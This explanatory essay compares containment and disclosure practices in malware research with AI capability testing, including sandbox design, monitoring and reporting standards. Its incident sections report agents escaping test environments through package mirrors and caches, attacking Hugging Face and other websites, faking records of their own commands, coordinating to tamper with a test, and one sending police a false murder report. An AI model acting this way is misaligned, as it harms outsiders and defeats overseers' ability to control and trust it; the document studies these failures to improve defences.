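Rossow and colleagues used a broader policy for the 10,670 samples in their 2012 study. They allowed web traffic, chat traffic and look-ups of Internet addresses, which malware may use to get instructions. They redirected harmful traffic, such as spam and infection attempts, to local decoys, and limited bandwidth and the number of simultaneous connections. They also used an intrusion detection system on the route to the Internet to detect any harmful traffic that got through.

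This was practical for so many samples, since nobody could have studied each one's traffic before permitting it. But it protected outsiders less than GQ's approach did. An attack on a website could use the same kind of connection as a request for instructions, and unless the researchers recognised the attack, only the limits would restrain it. They expected containment to cause little bias in their measurements, which mostly concerned inactive samples and traces of the laboratory.

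### Mail sinks that the bots notice

Redirecting a spam bot's mail to a local server can stop the bot from sending any. Rossow and colleagues observed spam bots that stopped running when a local server accepted every message. A researcher who saw only that the mail had stopped might conclude that the bots had none to send, or that their instructions had run out.

Kreibich and colleagues met a similar problem in June 2009 with Waledac bots, which checked the greeting that a mail server sends at the start of a connection and stopped if it wasn't Google's. The sink sent a different greeting, so the researchers let the bots send a single harmless test message to a real Google server. Soon afterwards, the laboratory's addresses appeared on a blocklist of suspected spammers, because Google had recognised the unusual way the bots identified themselves and reported them.

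The researchers stopped allowing test messages and improved the sink. When a bot first tried to contact a mail server, the sink connected to that server, copied its greeting and repeated it to the bot. They could also make the sink drop some connections at random, since real mail servers are not perfectly reliable.

A sink can also be too strict. Some bots broke the rules of the mail protocol, for instance by greeting the server more than once. The sink enforced those rules, so these bots never got as far as sending the text of a message. The number of connections looked normal, but the researchers were collecting little spam.

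The sink's settings affect what its records mean. The Grum bot's 144,997 mail connections led to 93,112 message transfers, largely because the researchers had set the sink to drop some connections. Counting connections as messages would have overestimated the bot's output by 56%. A bot from the Rustock family transferred about 1.6 messages per mail session, so counting sessions would have underestimated its output. Researchers should count the messages themselves and repeat some runs with different sink settings. If the output changes, they can't assume that the laboratory figure applies to an infected PC elsewhere.

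Even a perfect sink would not deal with the traffic that researchers forward. Kreibich and colleagues describe Botlab, another system for studying spam bots, whose operators stopped analysing new malware partly because even a harmless-looking message to a botnet might cause other bots to do damage. They argue, however, that if researchers can tell attacks from control traffic, tight containment can always prevent harm, though the malware may then stop working. This is convincing for attacks that come directly from the laboratory, but it doesn't fully answer the Botlab operators' concern about what other bots might do.

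### Simulated Internet services

Researchers can avoid forwarding any traffic to the Internet by building substitutes for the outside services. A laboratory might run its own server for looking up Internet addresses, along with websites, mail servers, and an imitation of the criminals' command-and-control server. About a fifth of the 36 papers that Rossow and colleagues surveyed either simulated the Internet or altered the malware to work without it.

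Simulation also makes an experiment easier to repeat. In *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems*, Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti point out that malware's behaviour depends on outside machines that the researchers don't control. A local substitute for those machines can give the same reply on every run, so a change in the malware's behaviour is less likely to be caused by a change in the replies.

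If an imitation server always supplies the same thousand addresses, researchers can measure how fast a bot sends mail but can't learn whom the criminals are currently targeting. Kreibich and colleagues say that fully closed systems take substantial effort to make useful and still sacrifice some fidelity. Rossow and colleagues consider simulation appropriate only in exceptional cases and say that researchers who use it should explain its limitations.

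Simulation works well for testing an AI agent when the testers can predict which services its task requires. A simulated company network can include imitation websites and mail servers that the agent can attack freely. It is much harder to imitate the whole Internet for an agent that may search for any manual or program.

### Dividing the constraints at DETER

Researchers can also make an experiment safer by restricting the software itself. At DETER, a shared testbed for computer security, John Wroclawski and colleagues proposed in 2008 that the experiment and the testbed should each impose some of the constraints. If the testbed's operators know nothing about what the software will do, the testbed has to prevent every kind of harm. If the experimenter can guarantee that the software won't do certain things, the testbed can restrict it less.

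Suppose a researcher wants to study a worm on a network that needs access to outside websites. The researcher could alter the worm so that it attacks only addresses in the laboratory, and the testbed could block the type of connection the worm uses to spread while still allowing web traffic. The worm could then reach an outside computer only if both constraints failed. According to Kreibich and colleagues, DETER relies on experimenters and operators to agree on a containment policy for each experiment.

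A restriction on the software is useful only if it leaves the behaviour under study unchanged. An experiment with a worm altered to stay within the laboratory might show how quickly an infection spreads there, but not how the original worm chooses its targets.

The approach is harder to apply to AI agents because testers can't guarantee how an agent will respond to a restriction. A researcher can inspect the altered code of a simple worm and see which addresses it can attack. Telling an agent to stay within a cyber range doesn't give the same assurance, because the agent may work around its instructions, as the ExploitGym agents did.

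### Every permitted service is part of the boundary

Software that takes over a service can reach whatever that service can reach, so the boundary of a test environment should include the services the sandbox uses. Testers often mistakenly leave them outside.

A package mirror, such as OpenAI's Artifactory, is a local service that holds copies of software from public registries. Letting the sandbox communicate only with the mirror seems safer than giving it direct Internet access. But Artifactory could itself contact outside systems, so agents still had an indirect route out even if the setting that blocked direct access worked perfectly.

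OpenAI's web cache had a similar weakness. It was meant to bring online content into some research runs under central controls, but it also let agents change things outside those runs. In May, agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face.

The improved mail sink in GQ is also part of the boundary, although it poses much less risk. It copies the greeting from the real mail server a bot is trying to reach, so the bot can choose which outside machines the laboratory contacts. The researchers limited this by connecting only the first time the bot tried each server.

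A safer package mirror would have no route to the Internet during a run. Testers would download and check the packages beforehand, and agents could read them but not add or change anything. Each run could have its own copy, so that damage to one wouldn't affect the others.

An agent limited to a package mirror can't get a package the testers didn't foresee. Some attacks might fail for that reason alone, which would make the agent look less capable. Testers can look through the records for failed requests, add the legitimate packages to the mirror and repeat every run of the affected tasks, including the successful ones.

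### Credentials

A password or access key can greatly increase what software can do through a small gap in containment. OpenAI gave many research runs the same credential for Artifactory, and agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting a flaw. A separate credential for each run, with permission only to read packages, would have made this harder and helped investigators trace each action to a run.

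Restricting the credentials used to download packages rarely harms the measurement, because downloading packages isn't usually the skill being tested. Finding passwords may be part of the test, however. An intruder on a real company network can often find them in files and messages, so a test range without any would be unrealistic. Testers can include passwords that work only inside the range.

Testers can't remove credentials that people have carelessly published on the Internet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used some of these credentials. Good control of the laboratory's own passwords wouldn't have prevented this, so testers also need to control what agents can reach.

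### Watching a run and stopping it

Monitoring helps only if a person or an automatic system can act on it in time. AISI's general security monitoring caught the July incident when data began leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI acknowledges in its incident report that real-time monitoring of the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

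Researchers can set GQ to automatically shut down a machine that contacts the same recipient too often, or restore one to a clean state if its bot has sent no mail for half an hour. The first rule protects outsiders. The second keeps the experiment running, but it also affects the results because it cuts short any long pause that is part of the bot's normal behaviour.

After its July incident, OpenAI connected its monitors of agents' reasoning to an alert system, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The activity could therefore continue for an hour before staff pause it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, 15 real systems ran Claude's malicious package in about an hour. Responding within an hour may therefore limit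 an attack without preventing it, so the most dangerous connections need to be blocked automatically. OpenAI is also working on a system to end tests if nobody responds to an alert.

Stopping one run is easier than stopping every run of a dangerous model. OpenAI began containment on 20 July and reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, but on 29 July staff found another copy still running. OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests by type of work, agent or task. These tools depend on a complete record of where each model is running.

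Testers also have to decide how to count stopped runs. Suppose that in 100 runs, the agent succeeds within the permitted range in 30, and a monitor stops another 10 because the agent left that range. Without the stops, the agent might have succeeded in anywhere from none to all of those 10, so its success rate would have been between 30% and 40%. Dropping the stopped runs gives about 33%, which assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others.

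### What AISI and OpenAI changed

AISI had chosen the open connection when models were less capable, and it wrote in its incident report that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as they improved. In August, it committed to giving its cyber ranges the finer network controls its other tests already had, adding monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and requiring testers to justify any Internet access.

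AISI also planned more checks that tasks are correctly specified and can be solved within the rules. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made it seem that agents could succeed only by going beyond the task. But agents also left the permitted scope in some runs where they had the information they needed, so better tasks alone would not have been enough. By 1 October, AISI had made security changes to its tests of frontier AI models, but further work remained.

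OpenAI first blocked outgoing connections from the affected research environment and removed Artifactory from it. These emergency measures closed the known routes but also took away a source of software that many tests had used. For the longer term, it committed to the following:

- High-risk runs will take place in virtual machines and have no direct or indirect Internet access. A cached service may supply content for specific tasks.
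- One set of network controls will operate around the sandbox, and an independent set will operate around the larger group of machines.
- OpenAI will isolate, restrict or replace supporting services that an agent could use to get around those controls.
- A compromised service will not be able to change its own network restrictions.
- OpenAI's own models will regularly attack the environment to look for weaknesses.

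Its August report lists these under the heading "Changes made", but describes several as still in progress. The plan addresses July's failures more directly than another repair to Artifactory would have. The cached service may still be a weakness, because agents misused an earlier version of this arrangement in May.

AISI's approach allows more realistic tests because testers can still argue for Internet access. OpenAI's is stricter for high-risk runs, but it may make it harder to learn what an agent could do if it had access to everything a human intruder can find online.

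### Checking that the boundary holds

Before a run, testers can put a harmless program in the sandbox, give it the same permissions as the software under test, and have it try to contact an outside server they control. The program should try every type of connection and every permitted service, because blocking web traffic doesn't necessarily block other routes. The testers should also open one route to confirm that the server records connections, since a broken server could make a leaking sandbox look closed.

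Experimenters also need to check that permitted traffic gets through. If a bot can't reach its command-and-control server, or an agent can't install an approved package, the boundary may be safe, but the experiment won't measure what they intended.

For a complicated policy, testers can generate artificial connections and check that the gateway handles each one correctly. GQ had no automatic check on its policies, which Kreibich and colleagues considered a deficiency. They suggested building a tool to create test cases from a policy.

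Failed escape attempts don't prove that a boundary has no holes. By 12:56 on 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory had failed, but an agent succeeded about 35 hours later. Testers therefore need capable people or models to search for new routes out, and to search again whenever the software, network or model changes.

During a run, the most useful record is one that the software under test can't alter. GQ records traffic both near the infected machines and where it leaves for the Internet. Researchers can compare the two records with the policy to see whether any prohibited traffic got out. They also review hourly and daily activity reports. An unexpected rise in forwarded connections may point to a faulty rule.

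Testers can repeat the harmless program's connections at intervals, since an agent or staff member may have changed something after the first check. OpenAI is adding automatic checks of this kind and tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm if anything touches them. In a hacking test, a decoy password should be placed outside the permitted range, because an agent that uses a password it found inside the range may only be doing its task.

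Independent controls offer protection against faults that the checks miss. If two controls each fail in 1% of runs, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in one run out of 10,000. In 50,000 runs, about five would have a way out. If both controls depend on the same faulty service, the number could be 500. Even five may be too low an estimate for capable agents, since an agent that has defeated one control can keep looking for a flaw in the other.

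Outside evidence can expose a mistake that the laboratory's records miss. Kreibich and colleagues regularly check whether their machines' addresses have appeared on blocklists. With the Waledac bots, the gateway had followed its rules, and the researchers learned only from a blocklist that they should not have permitted the test message.

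## How much of the experiment should be disclosed, and to whom?

A laboratory can learn from a blocklist that its traffic reached strangers, but it can't learn from one whether its results are right. To judge the results, outsiders need to know how the researchers ran the experiment. Some of those details could help a criminal, spoil the test for future use or reveal a company's secrets, so researchers have to decide what to publish and what to show only to people they trust.

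### What a reader needs to know

Readers need much the same details to check a conclusion, repeat the experiment or compare it with another one.

| Detail | Malware experiment | AI capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Software under test | Hash and family of each sample, and the date it first appeared | Exact model version, and how it differs from the released one |
| Set-up | Operating system, installed programs, simulated user activity | Prompts, tools and scaffold |
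| Effort | Date, length and number of runs | Date, token budget and attempts per task |
| Restrictions | Network connection and containment policy | State of the safety classifiers, and network access |
| Counting | Rule for deciding whether a run worked | Scoring rule, and which runs the testers excluded |

A hash lets another laboratory confirm that it has the same file, and the list of families shows whether 10,000 samples represent a hundred kinds of malware or three. The date of the experiment gives some idea of which criminal servers were still running. Without the containment policy, readers can't tell whether a bot sent no mail because it had received no commands or because it had detected the researchers' mail sink. The surveys described earlier found that malware papers have often left out such details.

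A 30% success rate in an AI test could come from the release version of a model, with its classifiers on and one attempt per task, or from an early version with the classifiers off and the best of five attempts counted. A company deciding whether to release the model would draw very different conclusions from the two results. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, advises publishing a test's limitations along with the score, since results vary so much with prompts, tools, scaffolds and time.

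Even the format of a test's questions can change the conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested its o3 model on virology questions that ask for help with faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better. The test's designers later ran a harder version in which the model has to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version may have been too easy to separate the two models, although its questions also differed slightly. Reed and colleagues could spot the problem because OpenAI had stated the format, but OpenAI had not explained how the format might affect the comparison.

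### Runs that nobody can repeat exactly

Some malware runs cannot be repeated, however fully the researchers describe them. Anyone with the right hash can obtain the version of Kuaizip mentioned earlier, but since April 2018 it has had nothing to download. A laboratory that ran it today would have the same program but not the servers that sent it instructions.

Researchers can preserve part of such a run by recording the network traffic. Others can then check the analysis, for instance by recounting the messages, but the recording doesn't show what the malware would have done with another hour or on a different computer. A substitute server that plays back the recorded replies may help, but only while the malware sends the same requests as before. If the original claim was about malware in general, a new team can test it on fresh samples. A different result would be hard to interpret, because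 it could mean either that the first team was wrong or that malware has changed.

AI models can also be unavailable, because a developer may withdraw an old model or test one that it never releases. OpenAI's internal research model, which ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, is an extreme case. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query it during their investigation because OpenAI had deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted research access. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

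This was sensible containment, but it meant that the investigators could only read records of what the agents had already done. Anthropic still had the models from its incidents, so it could replay key moments with different evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet do the same for its research model. However, a developer could keep a dangerous model encrypted and restore it for supervised replays in a closed environment. A second team would still have to compare rates of behaviour over many runs, because a model rarely produces the same transcript twice.

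### Reasons to withhold

The most obvious reason to withhold details of an experiment is that other people could misuse them. A working malware sample can infect computers no matter who sends it, and the transcript of an agent's successful attack may serve as instructions for repeating it. In tests of chemical and biological knowledge, the questions can be dangerous as well as the answers.

Agents may also find unpatched flaws in software that other people use. Researchers should tell the maker first and publish once users have had a chance to install a fix. This reason for delay mostly no longer applies once the flaw is gone.

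Test questions raise a different problem, because a published question can end up in the training data of later models. Suppose a share f of the questions has leaked and a model gets all of those right. If it could answer a share p of the questions without help, its expected score is

f + (1 − f)p.

A model that could answer 30% of the questions unaided would score 47.5% if a quarter of them had leaked. Someone who saw only the score couldn't tell that the model's ability hadn't improved.

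Agents can also read about a test while they are taking it. In OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, agents found the benchmark's published paper, and one told the others that the paper confirmed how the benchmark generates its flags from a default value. Publishing the method would have been safe if every user of the benchmark had replaced the default with their own secret. The paper also led the agents to believe, mistakenly, that a scorer would read their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe that attempts to defeat this imagined check and tamper with the test accounted for most of the activity on the message board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack.

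Malware researchers have a similar reason to be careful when describing their sandboxes. Readers need to know whether the laboratory used a home, university or company connection, but not its IP address, which a malware author could add to a list of addresses where the malware should stay inactive.

### Sharing part of an experiment

Researchers can keep test questions private and publish only the scores. This helps keep the questions from leaking, but it also prevents outsiders from finding and reporting mistakes in them. One remedy is to write 200 questions, publish a random half and keep the rest private. If a model then scored 62% on the public half and 45% on the private half, the 17-point gap would exceed the 95% margin of error of about 14 points, and leakage would be a likely explanation.

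When an outside tester uses the developer's interface, every private test question goes to the developer's computers. The tester therefore needs an agreement that the developer won't keep the questions or train on them.

Malware researchers can publish the hashes of their samples and give the files only to people who identify themselves and describe their containment. A hash lets laboratories check whether they used the same sample, but nobody can rebuild the malware from it. But whoever vets requests for the files may turn away a newcomer or a critic, who might be the most likely to find a mistake.

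Redacted material can still be informative. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) includes an invented test question about biological weapons with the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see what kind of answer the question requires, roughly how long a good answer is, and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test.

Publishing a single sample question also does little harm to a private test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included results from a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but no sample question, so Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the set tested simple recall or planning. Publishing one of the 33 could raise a later model's score by at most about three percentage points, and not at all if Anthropic stopped counting that question.

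For details too sensitive to publish even in part, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which attests in the published report that it has seen them. Readers have to trust that party's judgement. An attestation that the testers' methods were good is much more useful than an attestation only that a full description exists.

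### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version, from August 2025, covers question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so no more than 23 apply to any one test.

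The criteria cover most of the details in the right-hand column of the table above. A report meets the minimum for describing how testers tried to bring out a model's abilities if it lists the prompting methods, tools and scaffold. For full credit, it must also give the limits on tokens or time, explain how the testers designed the prompts, and include examples where possible. Other criteria concern the number of runs, the margin of error, which safeguards were on, and how human experts did on the same questions.

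A developer should also state what result would have changed its mind, and whether it decided this in advance. In one of STREAM's invented examples, the testers register beforehand that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks an ability. A developer that chooses the threshold after seeing the score can set it just above that score.

All of this information has to be in the report. A developer gets no credit for a detail that appears only in the original paper on the test. This causes some repetition, but it stops a developer from quietly changing a published test while readers assume the original description still applies.

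STREAM grades only how tests are reported, so a developer could describe a very poor test in full and get a perfect score. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. They also accept that even a very detailed report may not let others reproduce the results, since the model version, scaffold or questions may be private.

STREAM expects that it could be extended to cybersecurity fairly easily. Much of it would carry over, but none of its 28 criteria deals specifically with containment or with runs that testers excluded because the agent cheated. Readers of a report on an agent tested on a cyber range would need information about both, along with a list of the services the agent's sandbox could reach.

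### How three developers' reports did

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. Two of the three researchers graded most tests independently, and all three then settled disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

Taking the best example of each criterion from any of the three reports, they found that developers had at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and fully met eight of those. Individual tests scored much lower. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. No test in the Opus 4 report scored higher than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report scored higher than 5 of 19.

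The companies omitted different things. Unlike the other two, Google DeepMind gave margins of error for the virology test, but it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and possibly level on the others. The original report showed that the model had improved, but not that it was at about the level of an expert. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts on the virology test, because they took the harder version.

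No report met the other seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have overturned the developer's conclusions. The missing account of elicitation is probably the most serious omission for anyone relying on a low score.

All three auditors had helped to write STREAM, so they were judging the reports by their own idea of what matters. The companies had also published their reports before the standard existed. But Reed and colleagues deliberately chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, and some developers had published nothing comparable. The results are therefore more likely to overstate than understate the quality of the industry's reporting in spring 2025. They can't show how well developers have reported their tests in 2026.

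### What OpenAI showed its investigators

A published report contains what the developer chose to include. Outside investigators can ask for more, but much of what they learn depends on the terms of the inquiry. For the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on seven questions on 29 July 2026. These covered which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they hid anything or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the attack. OpenAI added the question about the test.

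The parties left out other matters, including how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs would be adequate. The investigators were to spend two days at the company but made three visits because the first batches of data were too incomplete.

| Visit | What OpenAI provided | What the investigators could do |
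|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries, then about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries | Write a partial draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | Answers about how staff had assembled the data | Decode shared files, estimate when actions took place, and begin matching messages to agents |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had | Follow the agents' joint projects from start to finish |

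OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. During the second visit, the investigators estimated that these contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI later repeated their analysis and put the share at about 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied the transcripts found by a simple search for use of the main message board. To test this set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that produced each one, and found it for 93 of them.

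Only the third visit revealed that agents had successfully faked records of their own commands. A report based on the first two visits would have described the attack reasonably well but missed this finding, one of the most important for anyone who relies on transcripts. Auditors therefore need to know how their data was selected and have a way to check what is missing.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. Wijk and colleagues responded by stating at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. This works much like a STREAM attestation. The marked redactions include how many times the agents' containers had reset and details of how OpenAI trained and used the research model. The private version had over 100 verbatim quotations from the models'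 reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased the rest and marked where they had done so.

Most of the redactions that are explained were made for commercial reasons. Those reasons deserve less deference than a risk of misuse because they protect the company, not the public. Information about the model's training might have helped other developers avoid producing a similar model.

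METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They deserve credit for saying so, but any voluntary inquiry has a similar weakness, because the investigators depend on the company for access. METR got its best evidence through two further invitations that OpenAI didn't have to send.

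Several claims remained beyond their reach:

- They saw only one transcript from before OpenAI wiped the old message board on 6 July. For the assurance that they had missed no critical step between 26 June and that date, they relied on OpenAI.
- OpenAI copied the later message board on 20 July. By then agents had gained administrator access to the machines that held it, so they could have altered the messages. The investigators thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.
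- They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

The investigators' account of what agents did between 8 and 13 July is therefore based on data they could test. Readers who want to know why the model behaved as it did, or whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, must still rely mostly on what the company says.

### A record of every run

Wijk and colleagues could reconstruct so much because OpenAI had kept the transcripts. A transcript doesn't necessarily show how the testers had set up the machine, however. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, argues that every AI test should leave a dated record of its configuration, much as engineers log each change to a live computer system. The record should include:

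- the version of the test environment;
- the network access that was actually in force;
- the permitted targets;
- the model and its safeguards;
- whether the run shared services with other customers' runs;
- where to find the remaining evidence.

Suppose a team makes 1,000 runs and reports 300 successes, or 30%. Three months later it learns that a faulty setting gave 100 of the runs Internet access. If the records show which runs these were and that 60 of them succeeded, the team can drop them and report 240 successes in 900 runs, or about 27%. It can also repeat those runs with the setting corrected and check the original 100 for harm to outsiders. If it knows only that 100 runs were faulty, and not which ones, the corrected rate could be anywhere from 22% to 33%, and the team would have to check all 1,000 for harm.

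Anthropic had to do something like this on a large scale when it searched its old transcripts for signs of Internet access. A record of the intended settings wouldn't have helped, because the machines were meant to be isolated. The record has to include a measurement, such as the result of checking the connection with a harmless program, as described earlier.

Malware laboratories need the same kind of record. If researchers discover in June that their mail sink has been rejecting messages from some bots since March, they can correct the affected results only if they know which version of the sink each run used.

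When a vendor runs tests for several developers, a fault one customer finds may affect the others. According to SC Media, Irregular traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to the same problem in one test scenario. The commentary recommends contracts that require a vendor to warn every customer whose runs used a faulty configuration, whoever found the fault, and to check old runs on request. The vendor can do this without revealing anything about its other customers' models or results.

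Such a promise is useless if the vendor has deleted its logs. One of Anthropic's incidents took place in January but was discovered only in August, so a laboratory that kept its records for six months would have deleted the relevant ones before anyone knew to look.

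## When does added realism justify added risk?

Before running an experiment, researchers have to decide how much danger to outsiders they will accept in return for a more realistic result. That depends on what they could learn from the extra realism. If it couldn't change their conclusion, or if they could learn the same thing from a safer design, they have no good reason to take the risk.

### Where the goals conflict

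Realism and safety usually conflict, but more risk doesn't always bring more realism. Researchers have to let a spam bot fetch its instructions to measure how much mail it tries to send. If they also let the mail out, they could learn how much of it gets past spam filters and whether anybody buys the advertised products, but thousands of strangers would receive it. For researchers who only want to count messages, letting the mail out adds risk but no useful information.

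Realism can also make conditions harder to control. Suppose testers give two AI models the same hacking task a month apart, both with live Internet access, and the newer model does better. It may be more capable, or somebody may have published a helpful manual in the meantime. A saved copy of the web would give both models the same material, but VUSec advises against measuring a system's performance on an emulated version when the real one is available, because the two rarely behave identically. A saved copy is therefore better for comparing models, while live access is better for estimating what a model could do outside the test.

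People who know about an experiment can protect themselves from it, but they may also behave differently, which could ruin the result. After an incident, transparency and safety sometimes conflict only over when to publish. According to AISI's incident report, the institute told GitHub what the agents had done, and worked with it to remove what they had left behind, before publishing anything.

### Where one measure serves two goals

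Some precautions also improve the measurement. Isolating runs from one another helps contain the software and keeps the results statistically independent. Checking that a task is solvable avoids counting an impossible task as the agent's failure, and it removes a common reason for agents to look for a way out of the test environment. Running a test offline protects other people's websites and stops the agent from copying a published answer.

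Researchers should adopt these measures before they argue about Internet access, because the measures take little effort and may make access unnecessary. Going offline is the least straightforward of the three, since a real attacker could look things up.

### Three positions on Internet access

Rossow and colleagues argued in 2012 that experiments become much more realistic if malware has Internet access. They set legal and ethical questions aside while making this argument, but they ranked containment as a "must" and Internet access only as a "should".

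This argument is weaker for AI agents because most of their ability is built in, whereas a bot cut off from its server lacks the instructions that make it worth studying. An agent may still need tools or manuals, but testers can often supply those in advance.

After its agents acted against real people in July 2026, AISI stopped granting Internet access by default and now requires testers to justify it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute also paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had completed the first phase of its security work, around 1 October. How strict the Internet access rule is depends on the people who apply it. Almost any test would be more realistic with an open connection, so added realism alone shouldn't count as a justification.

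The strictest position is full isolation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, which it considers unnecessary for training and most evaluation. Agents that need to practise browsing use a large collection of saved web pages. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic has cut live access for all its internal agent evaluations. Anthropic's models had exploited websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and one agent had sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder.

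Isolation means Anthropic will learn less, because it is dropping some evaluations altogether. Isolation is also hard to achieve. Agents that OpenAI had sent to look for weaknesses found flaws that let them out of their virtual machines, and they communicated through a processor's cache although they were supposed to be separate.

Isolation is the best default for an agent with its safeguards off. Exceptions should be limited to questions that a closed test can't answer. Malware researchers answered some questions of this kind by working on live criminal networks.

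### Buying from the Storm botnet

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich et al., 2008) measured how many people buy something after receiving spam. A laboratory experiment could not have measured this, because the result depends on the decisions of millions of real recipients.

The Storm botnet used some infected computers as relays between its spam-sending bots and the criminals' servers. The researchers ran their own relays and altered some of the spam instructions passing through them, so the links in the messages led to websites the researchers controlled. One site was a copy of an online pharmacy, where visitors could fill a shopping basket but got an error message when they tried to pay. In other campaigns, which normally tricked people into installing Storm, the researchers replaced the malware with a harmless program that reported back and then quit.

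Over 26 days, the bots sent about 350 million altered pharmacy messages, which led to 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, or about one purchase for every 12 million messages. A trial with a million messages would almost certainly have recorded no purchases, so the study needed to be this large. The researchers estimated that pharmacy spam from the whole botnet could earn about $3.5 million a year. That figure is much less certain than the purchase count, because they extrapolated it from 28 purchases and a rough estimate that they had intercepted 1.5% of the botnet.

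The people at risk were the spam's recipients, none of whom had agreed to take part. The researchers argued that the same bots would have sent these people just as much spam anyway, and that the researchers' links were safer than the criminals'. This is a strong argument, but it leaves out the option of discarding the spam that passed through the researchers' relays instead of altering it. Some bots might then have found other relays, but some people might have received less spam. Reviewers at a leading security conference accepted the paper.

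### Ten days in charge of Torpig

*Your Botnet Is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes how researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took over a network of computers infected with Torpig, malware that stole passwords and bank details. The infected computers used the date to work out which Internet domain to contact, and in January 2009 the researchers registered some of the upcoming domains before the criminals did. For ten days, until the criminals updated the malware, the computers sent their stolen data to the researchers.

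Each Torpig bot sent an identifier, so the researchers could count infected computers directly. They found about 183,000, which had used roughly 1.25 million Internet addresses. Counting addresses would have overestimated the botnet's size almost sevenfold. This finding mattered beyond Torpig because researchers and journalists often used address counts to describe other botnets.

The victims were exposed differently from the recipients of Storm's spam, because the researchers now held their private information, including the details of 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions. The researchers' own rules were to minimise harm to victims and to collect enough information to notify them. They worked with law enforcement, banks and Internet providers. They decided against sending the bots a new configuration, even a blank one, because it might have had unforeseen effects on an important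 machine, such as a hospital server.

But the researchers used the data for more than notification. They tested how quickly they could crack the victims' passwords, and they sorted some of the victims' private messages by subject. The password test produced useful knowledge about a common weakness. The reason for studying what the victims wrote about is less clear. The conference that accepted the Storm study accepted this paper a year later.

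### Deceptive patches for Linux

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota studied whether someone could hide security flaws in apparently helpful changes to open-source software. Using false names, they sent several small patches to maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They say they told the maintainers about the flaws before anyone could merge the patches, and supplied correct versions. A leading conference accepted their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits*, for 2021.

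The researchers later explained that they hadn't asked permission because the maintainers would then have been looking out for such patches. This was a real problem for validity, of the kind Campbell and Stanley described. Companies that test their staff with fake phishing emails avoid it by getting managers' approval without telling staff when the test will happen. Wu and Lu could have sought a similar arrangement with the project's leaders.

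They also learned very little from the live part of the study, in which they reported trying the method with three flawed patches. Even if the maintainers had approved all three, the true approval rate could have been as low as 37%, since three approvals in a row would still happen 5% of the time at that rate. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board later reported that maintainers had caught or ignored every deliberately faulty patch. Researchers can avoid deceiving anyone by studying how accidental flaws in old patches got past reviewers.

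The experiment made extra work for the maintainers. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, received more poor patches from the same research group and suspected another experiment, which the group denied. He banned contributions from the university, and developers re-examined 435 of its earlier ones. Most were fine, but checking them took time from people who had never agreed to help. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper. They had consulted their university's ethics board only after sending the patches, and the board had decided that the study wasn't research on human beings.

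### The Menlo Report's four principles

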